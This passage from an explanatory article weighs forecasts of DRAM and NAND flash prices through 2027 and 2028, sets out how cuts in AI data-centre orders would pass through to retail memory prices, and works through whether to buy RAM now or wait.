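| TrendForce | 30 July | DRAM tight in 2027, NAND easing in the second half | Sells market data to the industry |
| TrendForce | 12 August | New capacity eventually lowers DRAM prices | Same |
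| SK Hynix | Quoted on 15 August | Demand exceeds supply beyond 2030 | Sells memory |
| Deloitte | Quoted on 15 August | 2030 | Advises companies, sells no memory |

The chipmakers' forecasts deserve more trust on supply than on demand. Chipmakers know when their own factories will open, so they had good grounds for saying that little new capacity would arrive in 2027. Demand in 2029 or 2030 depends on how much their customers will want to spend on AI, and the chipmakers badly misjudged demand before the slump of 2022 and 2023.

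### Slower rises, falling prices and 2025 prices

A headline about "relief" can mean that prices are rising more slowly, that they are falling, or that they are back at 2025 levels. These stages could be years apart. The DDR5 chips in 16GB of RAM cost about $70 under contract in October 2025 and $384 in September 2026. If the price rises by 5% in a quarter instead of 50%, a laptop maker would pay $403. If it falls by 10%, the chips would cost $346, almost five times as much as in October 2025.

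The price would have to fall by 82% to return to $70. That would take more than four years if it fell 10% a quarter, or about a year and a half in a severe slump with falls of 25% a quarter. Windows Central expected no relief before late 2027 and thought prices would return to 2024 levels only after a long, slow decline, if at all.

Prices may also settle permanently above their old level. TechInsights reports growing expectations that memory makers' long-term profit margins will be higher than the averages of earlier cycles.

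A shortage can also continue after prices stop rising. If PC and phone makers cannot afford to pay more, chipmakers may struggle to raise prices even while they are unable to fill every order.

### How the forecasts changed in November

At an event in Seoul on 18 November, TrendForce forecast that conventional DRAM prices would keep rising through 2027, but by less and less. The percentages in the table come from EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). The last column shows the resulting price of memory that costs $100 in the fourth quarter of 2026.

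| Quarter of 2027 | Forecast rise | Price |
|---|---|---|
| January–March | 5–10% | $105–110 |
| April–June | 3–8% | $108–119 |
| July–September | 0–5% | $108–125 |
| October–December | 0–5% | $108–131 |

Counterpoint also expected smaller increases at first, then stable prices from around mid-2027. Neither firm forecast cheaper memory in 2027.

A week later, TrendForce lowered its 2027 revenue forecasts to $1.153 trillion for DRAM and $419.3 billion for NAND flash, according to 凤凰网's *TrendForce下调2027年存储器产值预估，DRAM合约价下半年有望持平* (2026). DRAM revenue would still grow by 69%, even with small price rises, because prices were much lower in early 2026 than at the end of the year. Based on the midpoints of TrendForce's quarterly figures, conventional DRAM would cost about 45% more on average in 2027 than in 2026. If chipmakers also shipped a fifth more memory, revenue would grow by about 75%.

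TrendForce lowered its forecasts partly because some Chinese cloud companies cut their planned purchases for 2027. North American cloud companies quickly bought the server DRAM this freed up, but their extra orders for solid-state drives did not make up for the Chinese cuts. According to すまほん!!'s *メモリ価格高騰、2027年後半以降終了か？* (2026), the Chinese companies bought fewer drives because they worried about getting enough AI processors to go with them.

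On 27 November, TrendForce forecast that, in its base case, DRAM contract prices would level off in the second half of 2027 and start falling for all types of DRAM in the first quarter of 2028, as growth in server shipments slowed and chipmakers' output kept rising. In its pessimistic case, meaning the worse one for chipmakers, prices would start falling in the fourth quarter of 2027 and fall faster in 2028.

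*Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim* (Morales, 2026) contrasts TrendForce's forecast with the chipmakers' own. The forecasts differ by years only for SK Hynix. Samsung had said the shortage would continue in 2028 without saying how long into the year, and a forecast of falling prices does not mean that supply will have fully caught up. The clearest conflict is with Micron, which said on 30 September that memory would be much tighter in its 2027 and 2028 fiscal years than in 2026, according to 鲍 in *美光电话会：2027年产能已售75%，看不到供需平衡拐点，物理AI将成下一个爆发点*. TrendForce expects prices to start falling in the middle of Micron's 2028 fiscal year, which runs from about September 2027 to August 2028.

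Jeff Pu, an analyst at GF Securities, also expected a sharp fall in 2028. According to TechRadar's *Ready for a return to 'pre-AI pricing' with RAM?*, his most likely case is that prices halve from a peak of $16 per gigabyte in 2027 to $8 in 2028, and the best case for buyers is a fall of up to 75%. The $16 is closer to Counterpoint's average for all DRAM, and can't refer to the DDR5 chips in the example above, which already cost $24 per gigabyte in September. So the percentages are more useful than the dollar amounts. Even a 75% fall from September's price would leave 16GB of those chips at $96, more than they cost in October 2025.

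TrendForce's forecasts for 2028 could easily change again. Its first forecasts for winter 2025–26 were far too low, even though they were made only one quarter ahead.

### The market in late November

The spot market for consumer DRAM, which includes much of the remaining trade in DDR4, was weak. Buyers preferred to use up their existing chips, according to すまほん!!, while Nanya and Winbond were replacing some of the supply that the largest chipmakers had moved to servers. Weak spot trading is not a reliable sign that contract prices will fall soon. Spot trading was already quiet in August, when a common 8Gb DDR4 chip cost $42.90, but contract prices kept rising.

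The outlook for NAND flash had changed more. TrendForce forecast that contract prices would be flat or fall by up to 5% in the first quarter of 2027 and begin a general decline in the second, according to 金融界's *TrendForce预测2027年DRAM产值1.15万亿美元 合约价涨幅逐季放缓* (2026). In July it had not expected the market to ease until the second half of 2027. But in October TrendForce had forecast a rise of 15–20% for the last quarter of 2026, so a 5% fall would undo at most about a third of that rise.

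GeekRadar's *Why SSD flash could get cheaper a year before RAM does* (2026) points out that shoppers may not notice a fall in flash prices. PC and phone makers were putting smaller drives in their products, which reduces demand for flash and helps lower its price. A laptop that costs the same but has 512GB instead of 1TB is worse value, even if its flash has become cheaper.

*RAM Prices in 2027* (Pritchard, 2026) reports that the average 32GB DDR5 kit cost about $675 in the United States and that the price was still rising. That is about 50% more than the price Tom's Hardware found in mid-October, though the earlier price may have been for a cheaper kit.

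Even so, the average kit cost less than the $768 its sixteen chips would have cost at September's contract price. Retail prices could therefore keep rising for a while after contract prices level off, as older stock runs out.

### What could bring the fall forward

Memory prices might fall if cloud companies stopped increasing their capital spending, even without cutting it. On TrendForce's August figures, their spending on memory would rise by about 117% from 2026 to 2027. If their total capital spending stayed at its 2026 level and memory still took the forecast 68% of it, their spending on memory would rise by about 45%.

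They would also get more memory for the money, since TrendForce expected the supply of server DRAM and HBM to grow by 27%. At that volume, $135 would cover an average price 14% above the 2026 average. But by the end of 2026, conventional DRAM already cost about 27% more than its average for the year, so prices would have to fall during 2027. This calculation is rough because the $135 also covers NAND flash, but it shows how much the high prices depend on AI budgets continuing to grow.

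TrendForce named several threats to that growth. The US midterm election results could slow data centre construction. Nvidia might change how it helps finance neoclouds, companies that rent out AI computing power and often rely on borrowed money. New US export rules restrict advanced chips for data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Fewer AI processors in Asia would mean less demand for the memory used with them.

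The fall in AI shares matters for the same reason. An index of chip shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November, 24/7 Wall St. reported. According to Reuters, investors were worried about financing, returns on AI spending and the effect of the midterms on data-centre construction. Lower share prices do not cancel orders by themselves, and the largest cloud companies can pay for much of their equipment from their profits. Neoclouds are more exposed because they need lenders and shareholders to keep providing money.

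Weak sales of phones and PCs could also help lower memory prices, but probably less. By late 2026 their makers had little room to absorb further increases, which is one reason TrendForce expected prices to level off. But the steep fall in phone and PC shipments in the third quarter had not brought memory prices down.

### What could delay it

When the Chinese cloud companies cut their orders for server DRAM, other cloud companies bought it instead. Less demand from one group of buyers may therefore not lower prices as long as others are waiting to buy the same memory.

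Long-term agreements also protect chipmakers from sudden cuts in orders. By the end of September, Micron had signed 26, up from 16 in June, and customers had committed to buy more than three-quarters of its 2027 output. The contracts are "take-or-pay", so a customer has to pay for the agreed volume even if it no longer wants the chips. Customers had also pledged $32 billion, most of it in cash deposits.

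That leaves less memory for everyone else. In September, Han (2026) reported in *Memory makers tighten supply as DRAM price rally extends into 2027* that these agreements were set to worsen the imbalance in 2027. Han's article draws on Gerry Chen, general manager of Team Group, a Taiwanese company that makes RAM kits. Team Group can charge more in a shortage, but it also has to find chips to sell.

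Micron expected demand for HBM to keep growing faster than demand for conventional DRAM until 2028, which would tie up more wafers. Chipmakers could also install machines in their new factories more slowly if they saw prices weakening. Even some investors who had become more cautious about 2028 expected supply to be very tight in 2027. Goldman Sachs cut its share-price targets for Samsung and SK Hynix in November, but thought 2027 might be the tightest year for DRAM supply in fifteen years, according to a summary on the news page of 第一财经's *机构：需求能见度低、供应链转趋保守，2028年DRAM合约价走跌风险升温* (2026).

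### How a cut in AI orders would reach the shops

Suppose several large cloud companies decide in January 2027 to build fewer data centres. They still have to pay for the memory covered by their agreements, so they first cut what they buy outside those agreements. If half of all DRAM is under agreements, a 10% fall in total demand becomes a 20% fall in demand for the other half. The price of that half could drop sharply while the average contract price hardly changes.

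Stockpiles would make the cut larger. A cloud company might use 100 units of memory a month and keep four months' worth in storage. If it cuts its use to 90 units a month and its stock to three months' worth, it needs 270 units in storage instead of 400. Over the next quarter it uses 270 units but buys only 140, because the other 130 come from storage. It used to buy 300 a quarter, so its purchases fall by 53%, while its use falls by 10%. TrendForce's pessimistic case includes this kind of stock reduction throughout the supply chain.

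If no other cloud company wants the memory, chipmakers have to find buyers elsewhere. They can put DDR5 chips on PC modules instead of server modules, and make less HBM. Switching a tenth of HBM's wafers to conventional DRAM would increase the supply of conventional DRAM by almost 3%, more than the DRAM shortfall TrendForce estimated for 2026. The first extra chips would take months to make.

Spot prices would probably react within days or weeks. RAM kits could follow soon after, since some module makers buy on the spot market and shops might want to sell expensive stock before prices fell further. PC and phone makers would get lower prices at the next quarterly talks, perhaps from April, but would first use up the memory they already had, which could take about three months. Laptops and phones with cheaper memory might therefore reach shops in the second half of the year.

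Laptop and smartphone prices might not fall much at first when memory gets cheaper. HP would have good reason to keep some of the savings because its profit margin on PCs had shrunk. Manufacturers could also pass on savings by adding RAM to a model without changing its price.

### Buying now or waiting

In August, Cooper advised people to buy only what they need. A simple way to test that advice is to take a 32GB kit at November's average price of $675 and follow it along two possible price paths. In the first, the shop price rises by 19% in 2027, in line with the midpoints of TrendForce's November forecast, and stays there in 2028, as might happen if the chipmakers are right about the shortage. In the second, it rises by 19% in 2027 and then halves in 2028, as in Pu's most likely case.

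| Date of purchase | Shortage continues | Price halves in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | $675 | $675 |
| December 2027 | $804 | $804 |
| December 2028 | $804 | $402 |

Waiting a year costs an extra $129 in both cases. Waiting two years either costs an extra $129 or saves $273. Even that saving is only about $11 for each month without the memory, so anyone whose computer is too slow to work on should probably buy now.

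An earlier downturn would not change the one-year result much. If the price rose as forecast in the first half of 2027, stayed flat in the third quarter and then fell by 10% in the fourth, the kit would still cost $689 that December.

The advice not to buy more than necessary is also sound. Suppose the shopper needs 16GB now and might want another 16GB in two years, and that 16GB costs half as much as 32GB. Buying 16GB now and 16GB in December 2028 costs about $740 if the shortage continues and $539 if prices halve, compared with $675 for buying all 32GB now. Waiting to buy the second 16GB therefore risks losing $65 for a chance to save $136, which is worth it on average if the chance of prices halving is better than about one in three. If 16GB turns out to be enough, the shopper saves $338.

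That option does not exist for phones or for laptops with soldered RAM, so buyers need to get enough memory for as long as they plan to keep the device. Many of these laptops still have a replaceable drive, and NAND flash is likely to get cheaper before DRAM. For these laptops, it makes more sense to pay extra for RAM now and add a larger drive later.
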